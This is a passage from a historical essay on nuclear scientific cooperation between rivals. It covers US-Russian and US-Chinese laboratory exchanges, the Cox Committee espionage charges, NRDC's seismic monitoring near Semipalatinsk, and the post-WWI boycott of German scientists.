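The clearest transfer took place at a workshop on dismantling warheads in Sarov in June 2000. Scientists from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory explained how they used a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to dissolve high explosive stuck to other warhead parts. The Russian specialists said that the United States "has given us a gift". In another project, a Russian institute and the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico each built a system for monitoring warheads in storage and transport. Andrey Sviridov, an engineer on the Russian system, says that the defence ministry later began installing some of the tested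 technology in its own facilities. His account is better evidence of adoption than anything from the 1960s, though he was involved in the project.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* says that more than 36 counterterrorism projects followed the September 2001 attacks. But much of the work dealt with containers, railway cars, sensors and procedures, and no participant describes handing over a PAL. Ding's comparison of Russia with Pakistan therefore partly compares different technologies, and Russia might have refused an American lock inside its warheads too.

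The cooperation carried some risk of leaking capabilities. The Russians believed that the American energy secretary had promised them modern high-speed computers, which can also simulate nuclear explosions. The State and Commerce Departments blocked the transfer, and the Russians resented it for years. Lev Ryabev, then Russia's deputy minister of atomic energy, says that joint research in computing, modelling and physics gave no practical solutions for warheads but helped the scientists who maintained them. He meant this as praise, though an American opponent of the exchange could have cited it as a reason for concern.

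Ding dates the exchange to 1994–2007, but the agreement expired in 2005 and the last projects closed in about 2009. Participants disagree about why the exchange ended. Several Americans think it lost focus after 2000, when officials added arms control and brought in more laboratories. Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov laboratory also blames American demands for new documents on liability and intellectual property. Voznyuk says the authorities rejected joint computer modelling of dismantlement, and that in 2003 politicians told the laboratories to sign no new contracts. By then the scientists had known one another for a decade. Their trust had helped to start the exchange but could not sustain it once the governments lost interest or the subjects became too secret.

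### What four cases can prove

Russia in the 1990s differed from Pakistan and China in other ways besides its scientists' contacts. The Cold War had just ended, both presidents backed the work, and both governments feared losing control of Soviet weapons. The Russian laboratories were also short of money. Yuri Barmakov, who directed one of them, admits that his institute began the work out of "curiosity and materialistic interest", although Voznyuk denies that money was the main motive. Because only one of the three complex cases succeeded, nobody can tell which of these conditions was necessary.

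The cases are more useful for showing how sharing happens. Interviews and documents can show what officials feared when they refused to share, and whether trust came before the sensitive work or grew out of it. In Russia, some trust came first. A case of rivals sharing complex weapon technology with no earlier contact would count strongly against the theory, but none of Ding's four cases is of this kind.

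The results also depend on what counts as success. In the Soviet case it meant that Moscow heard about the PAL, and in the Russian case that engineers worked together and exchanged methods. The benefit that matters is a lower chance that a weapon is stolen or used without authorisation, and neither case measures that.

### Objections to sharing safety technology

A safety device can lead people to take more risk by making an activity seem safer, which is known as risk compensation. Something like this happened with PALs. The American armed forces resisted the locks until they saw that locked weapons could be spread out in a crisis without losing control of them. Kennedy, too, had held back new weapons from Europe until the locks were on their way. The locks made each weapon harder to misuse, but they also allowed more weapons to be kept in exposed places.

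This objection is strongest for a country with a small arsenal that it keeps unassembled. Pakistan has reportedly stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which protects them better than any code. If having locks led its generals to assemble the weapons, American help could make an accident or theft more likely. The objection is weaker for a rival that would keep its weapons ready anyway. The Soviet Union put warheads on its silo missiles because it had built missiles that could stay on alert, and there is no evidence that advice about locks encouraged this.

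Sharing locks may also look like approval of a country's nuclear weapons. This hardly mattered with Moscow, since the United States had long accepted the Soviet Union as a nuclear power. Pakistan, however, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers promise not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. An American lock in a Pakistani bomb would have looked like a reward for building it. Supporters of sharing can reply that withholding a lock would not take away the bomb Pakistan already had. But other governments considering a bomb would be watching, and it is hard to judge what they would conclude.

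Sharing can also worry the recipient. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. A rival can avoid this danger by taking only the idea and building the device itself, as the Soviet Union could in the 1960s. With complex equipment, each side can test the other's device, as Sandia and the Russian institute did with their monitoring systems. This would be much harder with a lock inside a warhead, because neither country would hand over the warhead.

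## Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists were in contact from 1978 until 1999, when a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing warhead secrets and the Chinese side broke off contact. During those years the Americans gave China considerable training in guarding nuclear material, but never the locks it asked for. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Hecker helped design the exchange as director of Los Alamos and later spent years trying to revive it, so he has a stake in how it is judged. He also reports several things that count against his case.

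### From a physics tour to the test site

In July 1978 twelve Chinese scientists spent two days at Los Alamos during a tour of American laboratories. They were mainly interested in nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. One of them, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Yang had known a Los Alamos physicist since 1964, when both worked in Copenhagen. He also had close ties to China's nuclear weapons programme, which few people knew about even in China. For the next 16 years he was the main go-between for the two countries' weapons establishments.

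In 1982, Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Lop Nur test site in north-western China. Agnew was the first person from the West to see it. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, and Agnew said he told them very little.

### Training in nuclear material accounting

In 1984 China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and American laboratories began training Chinese specialists in nuclear material accounting. This work involves measuring the plutonium and uranium at each site and checking the results against the records to detect theft. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at Los Alamos or at Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York. Their leader, Sun Zuxun, had first come to Los Alamos for a year of basic physics. The group later set up China's accounting system and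 applied it first to the country's two nuclear power plants.

This is the best evidence of norm transfer in the Chinese case, because Hecker can name the people who learned the practice and the plants where they used it. It doesn't show that the laboratories made China want the practice. Yanliang Pan, who has worked with Hecker on this history, argues that Chinese leaders committed to non-proliferation in principle because the United States demanded it before it would sell them civilian nuclear technology. In 1996, after learning that a Chinese state company had sold ring magnets to Pakistan, Washington used the same leverage to insist on stricter export controls. American experts then advised China on writing them. China seems to have adopted the rules for the sake of trade, and its specialists learned to apply them through the laboratories.

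The training also spread slowly. In March 1994, ten years after the training began, Hecker visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the civilian institute near Beijing that Sun now ran. He found nuclear safety and security practices there lax or non-existent.

### The laboratory programme of 1995–1998

Hecker returned from that trip convinced that China's weapons complex needed the kind of help Russia was getting. He wanted to begin with basic science to build trust, then work towards the safety of the weapons themselves. The State Department approved contacts in July 1994, and in 1995 the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, agreed to a joint programme.

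The programme was much narrower than Hecker's plan. The State Department restricted it to subjects such as protecting and accounting for nuclear material, export controls and ways to monitor treaties. Marco Di Capua, a physicist who handled Chinese affairs at Lawrence Livermore, describes the controls in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Officials from six parts of the government approved each topic. Chinese visitors stayed out of classified areas, except the director's office. Americans travelling to China brought their own interpreters, spoke English even if they knew Chinese, and reported to counterintelligence officers when they came home. At its peak the programme paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of three laboratories.

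The programme's main product was a demonstration at Sun's institute in the summer of 1998, where Chinese officials and plant managers saw working equipment for guarding and measuring nuclear material. Scientists from both countries also wrote a bilingual manual. The programme collapsed within months, leaving the weapons complex little time to adopt anything. Hecker writes that nobody can be sure how much the defence sites took up, because the Americans lost direct contact with them, but he later writes that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. He supports the later claim by arguing that the civilian institute passed its knowledge on to the weapons academy, which is possible but hard to check.

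### The test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. American officials had hoped the laboratory programme would encourage China to sign, but it came too late to be the cause. In March 1994, before the State Department had approved any part of it, Du Xiangwan, a vice-president of the weapons academy, told Hecker that China would sign after a few more tests, which it did. The first joint workshops took place in 1996.

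Earlier contacts may have mattered more. Du had represented China at Pugwash seminars in Beijing and knew several of the American physicists who had argued for arms control. Di Capua gives more weight to the treaty negotiations in Geneva, which he thinks had already interested the academy's leaders in arms control.

The laboratory visits could also have reduced resistance to a test ban, since weapons scientists have less reason to oppose one if they believe they can keep warheads reliable without testing. In October 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker's group that they were working out how to do this, much as the Americans were. The same skills, though, help a country keep a larger and more modern arsenal.

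On 7 October 1994, during the week of Hecker's visit, the academy exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur. His hosts did not tell him about the test, and he learned of it only later. According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whose work Hecker cites, it demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads.

### Why China did not get locks

During Agnew's visit to Lop Nur, Chinese specialists asked for help with permissive action links. He took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This reading was doubtful, because the treaty counts any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear power, and China had tested one in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

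Warhead safety came up again in 1994. Hecker's team had concluded that the Chinese designed their warheads mainly for reliability and left safety to strict procedures. The warheads did not seem to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosive cannot set off a significant nuclear blast. They also seemed to lack the newer explosives that are less likely to go off in an accident. The Chinese scientists said they were particularly interested in working on built-in safety and security, but the State Department left weapon safety out of the programme.

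By then most officials in Washington were worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Officials with those worries would expect a shared design to spread to other countries. The State Department also did not want the public to think that the United States was supporting China's nuclear weapons. And a modern lock was hard to share without discussing the warhead around it, as Ding's theory of complex safety technology predicts.

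Chinese fears are harder to document. Hecker reports no Chinese worry about a hidden American switch of the kind Pakistan feared. Chinese officials had long distrusted arms control, and in 1964 their government called the partial test ban "a big fraud" meant to protect the existing powers' nuclear monopoly. They also kept science and diplomacy apart. Yang warned Hecker in 1994 to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing".

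Hecker's team suspected in 1994 that China might already have had help from Russia with locks for its nuclear weapons. If so, the American refusal did not keep locks from China. By refusing, the United States also lost a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

### The Cox Committee's charge

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear weapons laboratories. *China's Technology Acquisitions*, a summary by the Congressional Research Service, records that the committee's members from both parties approved the final report unanimously. The public version appeared on 25 May 1999.

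The House Select Committee (1999) charged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. The most important was the W-88, a compact warhead carried by Trident submarines. Another was the W-70, which had a "neutron bomb" version designed to kill with radiation and cause less blast damage. The committee said that the thefts had gone on for two decades, had helped China to build and test modern weapons, and would shape its next generation of warheads. It also warned that stolen computer codes, which simulate how a weapon behaves, could speed up Chinese work. It listed "extensive interactions" with scientists from the American weapons laboratories as one of the ways China collected information, and this put the approved exchanges under suspicion.

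Much of the evidence on the W-88 came from a Chinese informant who walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with a classified Chinese document that contained details of the warhead. His motives and sponsors were never made clear in public. The committee took up the nuclear allegations only in the last two months of its work, and they fill about 35 of the report's more than 900 pages.

The press was already reporting on a suspect when the public version came out. On 6 March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there. Prosecutors accused Lee of moving large amounts of restricted weapons data, including computer codes, to an insecure computer system, but never charged him with espionage. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement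 by arguing that his release would threaten the nuclear balance. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him as he released him. The newspaper later admitted that it had trusted its government sources too much. Hecker calls Lee's security violations "egregious", but nobody has proved that Lee or anyone else at Los Alamos passed the secrets to China.

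### The technical rebuttals

In the Stanford volume that includes Di Capua's chapter, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky answered the committee's nuclear charges. He thought the W-70 was irrelevant, because neutron bombs were meant for stopping massed tanks and China had tested one in 1988 but never deployed it. As for the W-88, China had tested a warhead that might use similar principles, but it was believed to be larger and was certainly not a copy. Three of the codes that the committee listed as acquired by China were reactor-engineering codes available around the world. Weapons codes were less useful than they might seem, because their authors tune them to particular designs with data from their own tests. Panofsky quoted Agnew's view that no responsible designer would stockpile a weapon based on foreign codes. He thought the best protection was to bring the test ban into force, because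 China would still have to test any new design.

The critics had interests too. Panofsky had advised China on building a particle accelerator, Di Capua had worked on the exchange, and Michael May, who edited the volume, was a former director of Livermore. Panofsky argued that even in the worst case the loss of W-88 information would not be a significant military concern, partly because he expected China to keep only a few dozen missiles able to reach the United States. Later events have weakened this argument. Hecker now puts the Chinese arsenal at perhaps 600 warheads and says that tests from the 1990s prepared the way for missiles carrying several warheads each.

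A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence agencies' damage assessment in April 1999. It concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably sped up parts of its programme by showing designers which paths to pursue. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The agencies could not tell how much China owed to spying and how much to publications, meetings with foreign scientists or its own work. The Rudman panel, a presidential advisory group that was scathing about security at the Energy Department, sided with the intelligence agencies against the Cox Committee on this point, according to Arms Control Today.

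### Espionage and approved exchange

China almost certainly stole secrets, but the committee did not show that it got them through the exchanges. The W-88 information cannot have come from the programme's workshops, which began in 1996, because the informant produced his document in 1995. It could in principle have come from a conversation during an earlier visit, but many people at the Energy Department, the Defense Department and their contractors had access to details of the W-88, and investigators never traced the leak to any one place. A timeline from the American Institute of Physics (1999) lists the theft of W-70 data from Livermore, but that is not evidence that official visitors took the data.

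Knowledge of how to run a weapons laboratory is a subtler and more plausible leak. Hecker argues that China wanted this knowledge more than it wanted particular designs. Its scientists studied how American laboratories hired from universities, tied experiments to computer codes and mixed basic research with weapons work. China's weapons academy later reorganised itself along similar lines and opened its own graduate school. Hecker offers this as an answer to the charge of theft, but it was still a capability leak, and counterintelligence officers can do little to stop a visitor from noticing how a laboratory is organised.

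It is unclear how much of this passed through the laboratory visits. Thousands of Chinese students learned the same habits at American universities, and the Americans published their methods for maintaining weapons. China's weapons complex also made most of its progress after the exchanges stopped. By then, Chinese weapons laboratories were also working with Russian ones. That collaboration began in 1992 or 1993, covered subjects closer to weapons physics than anything the Americans allowed, and was still going on in 2020.

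### What American visitors learned

The Americans gained intelligence of their own. Agnew picked up rock samples in the tunnels at Lop Nur, with his hosts' permission, and gave them to Los Alamos for analysis. The strength of seismic waves from an underground explosion depends on the surrounding rock as well as the power of the bomb. Pan says the United States later used what visitors learned about the tunnels' geology and depth to estimate the power of Chinese tests more precisely.

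In June 1990 a group of five visited Lop Nur and several weapons sites. The trip had been planned for 1989 but was postponed after the Chinese government crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only two of the five, the head of the Los Alamos weapons programme and his wife, were full weapons scientists. The other three were involved in intelligence work.

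China may have allowed this because a small nuclear power deters its rivals better if they know its weapons work, although Hecker attributes it to the country's wider opening to foreign science. The approved visits gave the United States information it could hardly have obtained otherwise, and nobody accused the Americans of theft. Panofsky complained in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the Cox Committee listed losses without weighing them against gains like these.

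### What survived the break

Chinese institutions began cancelling exchanges in February 1999, after the committee's first conclusions became public. They postponed joint work on detecting nuclear tests and a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, the foreign ministry's arms control chief, withdrew from a meeting at the Sandia laboratory because he thought a Chinese official's presence there would inflame passions further.

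The accusations had damaged the Chinese scientists' standing at home. State media reported the charge that China's bombs depended on American secrets, and many people believed it. Hecker heard that even relatives of the weapons pioneers looked at them differently. When he tried to restart the programme in 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official in charge, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Neither that administration nor the next sent the letter, and the programme never resumed.

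Work with China's civilian institutes survived. In 2005 American laboratories helped stage a second demonstration of security technology, and before the 2008 Olympics they helped secure radioactive sources at 11 facilities near the venues. Hecker says it took several visits to convince his Chinese colleagues that nuclear terrorism was their problem too. Some evidently needed little persuading, since he also says that Hu Side, the former head of the weapons academy, raised the Olympics with him in January 2004. In 2016 a nuclear security training centre, which the two governments had agreed to set up, opened outside Beijing.

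After moving to Stanford University, Hecker could again meet people from the weapons academy, because he no longer represented a government laboratory. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker 2023) describes six workshops that Stanford held in Beijing between 2014 and 2019. In one, young specialists from both countries imagined how terrorists might obtain radioactive material and attack an invented city. In the next, they tested ways of detecting the material before it arrived. The organisers largely avoided the problem of transferring technology by discussing threats and what a security system should do, but not the design of equipment. The last two workshops dealt with North Korea. The pandemic stopped the programme in early 2020. The organisers report strong attendance and Chinese requests for more workshops, which suggest that participants found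 the programme useful but are little evidence of whether it changed security at any site.

In 2018 the American government sharply restricted civilian nuclear exports to China, and official cooperation on nuclear security later broke down. Private experts still meet, and on 28 and 29 July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, held talks with two Chinese organisations at the training centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), the participants discussed the use of AI to detect intruders at nuclear sites, the security of new types of reactor, and a norm against attacking peaceful nuclear facilities. The meeting produced a list of ways the two governments could cooperate, but officials would have to act on them.

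## American seismometers at the Soviet test site, 1986–1988

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation, had more freedom than the American weapons laboratories, which could discuss with China only what Washington allowed. In July 1986 it sent seismologists to Kazakhstan to set up instruments about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk. The Los Angeles Times (1986) described the station as the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. The Soviet government had temporarily stopped testing, and the American government had refused to do the same, arguing in part that nobody could be sure the Soviets were not cheating.

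### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 put the same limit on single explosions for purposes such as excavation. The US Senate had approved neither treaty by the mid-1980s, but both governments said they were keeping to the limit. From 1981 American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

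The negotiators had expected each side to check the other's tests from seismic waves recorded outside the testing country. Instruments all over the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but the dispute was over whether seismologists could tell 150 kilotons from 300. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, gives the sceptics' view that remote seismic estimates were not accurate enough. A complete ban raised a separate problem, because a government might try to hide a small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the signal.

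### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion in two steps. They first measure its P waves, the compression waves that travel through the Earth and usually arrive first. The magnitude is the logarithm of the wave's height divided by its period, with a correction for distance, averaged over many stations. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, or explosive power, with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this one for large explosions in Nevada:

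log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The formula holds only for Nevada, where hot rock far below the surface absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is cold and old and lets the waves through, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. Seismologists have to subtract the difference before they use the formula. Without that correction, a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, about as large as any at Semipalatinsk in the years after the limit took effect, gives 2.80 on the right-hand side. That means a yield of about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit.

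In 1977 the American government settled on a correction of 0.2. That lowers the magnitude to 6.0 and the yield to about 355 kilotons, still an apparent violation. Evernden and Marsh argued for a correction of 0.45, which gives a magnitude of 5.75 and a yield of about 173 kilotons, roughly half the government's figure. That is still over the 150-kiloton limit, but a further error of only 0.05 in the magnitude would account for the excess, and they did not think such results proved cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, cites other calculations in which the six largest tests at the site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 150 kilotons. The study concludes that the Soviet record was consistent with the treaty.

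American officials had reason to know about the problem. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also carries seismic waves well, and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that a government scientific panel accepted the need for a correction in 1977 but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, so as not to underestimate any Soviet test. The smaller correction was a reasonable precaution against missing a violation, but it made the resulting estimates a poor basis for accusing the Soviets of one.

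Yield estimates also vary at random, whatever the rock. Officials put this uncertainty at a factor of two, and a Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or less, and that a cheater could not know whether the estimate would come out high or low. Seismologists can reduce the uncertainty by combining independent kinds of wave. If each method has an uncertainty of a factor of two, combining two reduces it to 1.6 and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Combining methods does not correct for the effect of the rock. That requires a calibration shot, an explosion at the site whose yield both sides know.

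### How the agreement came about

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. American officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and might still be conducting small ones. That October Evgeny Velikhov met Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen. Velikhov, a fusion physicist, was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, chaired the Federation of American Scientists. Velikhov suggested inviting credible outsiders to monitor the halt, and von Hippel began looking for some.

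He found three candidates, who came to a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. According to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019), only one of them could go ahead. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an association of legislators, could not monitor the halt unless the United States joined it. Jack Evernden worked for the US Geological Survey, which the Reagan administration would not allow to take part. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, faced no such restriction. He also had his own proposal and had brought NRDC's chairman, who could sign on its behalf.

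Velikhov and NRDC's chairman signed an agreement on 28 May to set up three jointly staffed seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence for the instruments in just over a week. The first station was working on 9 July.

According to Von Hippel and Kurokawa, Gorbachev put the project to the Politburo, where hardliners strongly opposed it, and afterwards suggested to Velikhov that they drop it. Velikhov said he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." This account comes from Velikhov through von Hippel, and it makes Velikhov look good. Cochran (1987) writes in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that Velikhov already had government approval when he signed the agreement. Other officials may have approved the project before the Politburo discussed it.

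### What the stations could record

By the end of August the three stations were running with portable instruments on the surface. Soviet crews then drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep in the granite, where there is less noise, for seismometers that pick up high frequencies. High frequencies help reveal a test during a distant earthquake, which shakes the ground mostly at low frequencies. In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev a Norwegian recording in which an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands seemed to hide a small Soviet test. The test stood out once analysts filtered out the low frequencies.

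When Soviet testing resumed on 26 February 1987, the stations had to shut down for each test, so they could not record the explosions whose size was in dispute. A military officer flew to each station a few days before a test, and the staff shut down and sealed the instruments. He returned the day after the test to let them restart. Transport was so slow that the stations were off about half the time in the first weeks.

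The seismometers could still help measure how the rock affected seismic waves. P waves lose as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as they do in the other direction, and the American government knew the size of its own tests, so recordings made near Semipalatinsk of Nevada explosions could be used to measure the correction for this loss. In 1987 the two teams also set off chemical explosions of known size near the test site. An instrument 255 kilometres away clearly recorded one equal to 10 tons of TNT.

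Cochran thought the shutdowns tolerable because the project was meant to catch secret tests, and NRDC was now getting advance notice of Soviet tests that Moscow had never announced before. His reasoning is fair for verifying a complete ban, under which the host would have no lawful tests to hide and so no excuse for switching the instruments off. But a station that shuts down whenever the host asks is of little use for verifying a limit on testing.

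### Objections in Washington

The Reagan administration preferred to measure the yield of nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. Officials claimed that this was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but it depends on knowing the exact distance between the bomb and the cable. Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in that distance changes the result by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also cannot detect secret tests, because it works only on tests that the host has announced.

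The Reagan administration used visas to press for CORRTEX. It would let Soviet seismologists invited to help with the Nevada stations visit them only if they first watched an American nuclear test and a CORRTEX demonstration. The Soviet government refused to let the seismologists attend, so they were allowed only seven days in the country and had to choose the station sites while in California, using slides, rock samples and maps. Cochran complained that American scientists were freer to travel and work in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues were in the United States.

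NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) names Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, as a public critic of the project, but also mentions quiet help from others in the government. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal for 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union, while one of its negotiators complained that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a test ban valued the limits of CORRTEX because time spent on it delayed demands for a complete ban.

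The officials had a better case on the complete ban than on the 150-kiloton limit. Three stations around one site could not rule out tests elsewhere in the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment found no convincing evidence that even an extensive network inside the country could reliably identify muffled explosions below one or two kilotons.

On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC credited the vote partly to the project. Christopher Paine, then a congressional staffer, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even campaigners for a ban had thought the measure had no chance. House and Senate negotiators dropped it that autumn, and the United States went on testing until 1992.

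### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help diplomats settle the argument about methods for measuring nuclear explosions, and they decided to try the methods on real ones. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988, and each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The warhead exchange of the 1990s grew out of this work.

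The Nevada result embarrassed the advocates of CORRTEX. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine collected, the CORRTEX cables gave readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while distant Soviet seismometers gave 140. Washington said the test was under the limit, and it probably was, since the readings were close enough to the limit to be within the error claimed for CORRTEX. American officials had not made the same allowance for error when judging Soviet tests. Sykes and Ekström (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons for the Semipalatinsk explosion from seismic waves.

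The final verification rules gave both methods equal weight. The Senate approved the two treaties on 25 September 1990, and the 1974 treaty was ratified on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes ratification to the success of the joint experiment. Van der Vink and Paine think the long delay was due more to American disputes over whether to limit testing at all. Neither man was neutral, since Paine had joined NRDC and van der Vink had directed the study for Congress, but Gaffney's remark supports their view.

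### Gorbachev or the scientists

Gorbachev made the project possible. Before Cochran brought his proposal to Moscow, Gorbachev had halted testing and said that verification would be no obstacle. Velikhov's influence also depended on him. The United States had already proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1979, and the Soviets had accepted within months. Washington withdrew the offer because of the technology export controls that followed the invasion of Afghanistan.

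Still, if Velikhov's story is true, Gorbachev would have let the project drop in 1986 had the Americans not already arrived. The scientists decided when the project happened and what form it took. Risse-Kappen, in *Ideas do not float freely*, argues that explanations of the end of the Cold War have to combine international influences with domestic politics, and this case fits that argument. The Americans supplied the instruments and the money, and Velikhov had the access needed to use them.

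NRDC deserves much less of the credit for ratification. Reagan offered the Soviets a CORRTEX demonstration in April 1986, before NRDC's agreement with the Academy. A Soviet official later told Paine that Moscow went along with American wishes on testing to protect talks on larger arms cuts. The joint experiment would probably have happened without the private stations.

The private project did leave behind a network of seismic stations. Under a second agreement, in June 1987, NRDC and the Academy began moving the stations away from the test site to places across the Soviet Union. In 1988 an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey took over the American side, later with government money. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, lists the three Soviet stations that the treaty rules set aside for American measurements.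 Two of them, Obninsk and Arti, were among the new sites, a concrete link to a treaty that most unofficial exchanges have not had.

### What each side learned about the other

The project gave Gorbachev good publicity. Velikhov held a scientists' conference in Moscow that July, and *Pravda* put Gorbachev's meeting with the participants on its front page. Critics could fairly say that Americans were lending their names to a Soviet campaign. But Gorbachev also took a risk that a joint declaration would not have carried, because the instruments could have shown that he was lying.

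Both sides gained some military information. Better estimates of Soviet yields helped the United States judge how powerful Soviet warheads were, and Cochran pointed out that Soviet scientists could use the same methods on American tests. This information concerned a rival's strength and was not a capability leak. The participants were academic seismologists who knew few weapons secrets, and American officials attacked the project for its politics and accuracy, not for leaks.

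The exchange was unusually safe because it produced a verification method. A seismogram records how the ground moved but does not reveal how the bomb works. The same property would be valuable in verifying agreements on AI. Americans and Soviets ran the stations together and saw the same data, so neither had to take the other's word for a reading. The governments' own experiment was less open. The American administration kept the results classified, along with the yields of five earlier Soviet tests, although Cochran says the Soviets did not object to publication.

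Some verification work carries more risk. In July 1989 Cochran and Velikhov arranged a test of radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, to see whether inspectors could tell which ships carried nuclear weapons. A Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from a warhead 70 metres away. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that Soviet physicists later told them the system had already flown over American ships.

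## The boycott of German scientists after the First World War

The American and Soviet seismologists in Kazakhstan worked together while their governments argued. After the First World War, by contrast, academies in the victorious countries kept scientists from Germany and its wartime allies out of international scientific organisations and most international congresses from 1919 to 1926, although their governments had made peace. Economists have measured how much the flow of knowledge between the two sides fell, but the boycott's effect is hard to separate from the war's.

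### The manifesto and the gas

On 4 October 1914, 93 German scholars, scientists and artists published an appeal "To the Civilized World", now known as *The Manifesto of the 93*. German troops had invaded Belgium two months earlier and burned part of Leuven, including its university library. *The Manifesto of the 93* (1914) denied that Germany had caused the war, or that its soldiers had harmed a single Belgian civilian except in self-defence. The signatories included the physicists Max Planck and Wilhelm Röntgen and the chemist Fritz Haber. Two weeks later, 3,000 German university teachers endorsed a declaration that Europe's culture depended on a German victory. That month, the British chemist William Ramsay called in *Nature* for "restrictions of the Teutons" after the war.

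Haber went on to lead Germany's work on poison gas, with a team that included seven past or future Nobel laureates. On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, killing around 5,000 French soldiers, according to *International Knowledge Flows* (Iaria and Waldinger, 2015). Gas made the hatred worse, but it cannot explain why the Allies blamed only one side. The French had used tear gas first, and a Nobel laureate, Victor Grignard, led their chemical weapons research. A boycott based on weapons work would have excluded many of the boycotters' own colleagues.

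The boycotters also had a professional motive. Before the war, German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and German was a leading language of science. According to *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* (2013), an article in a German medical journal, the Allied academies wanted to stop Germany from regaining that position. Boycotters with this aim had a reason to continue the boycott regardless of what the Germans did.

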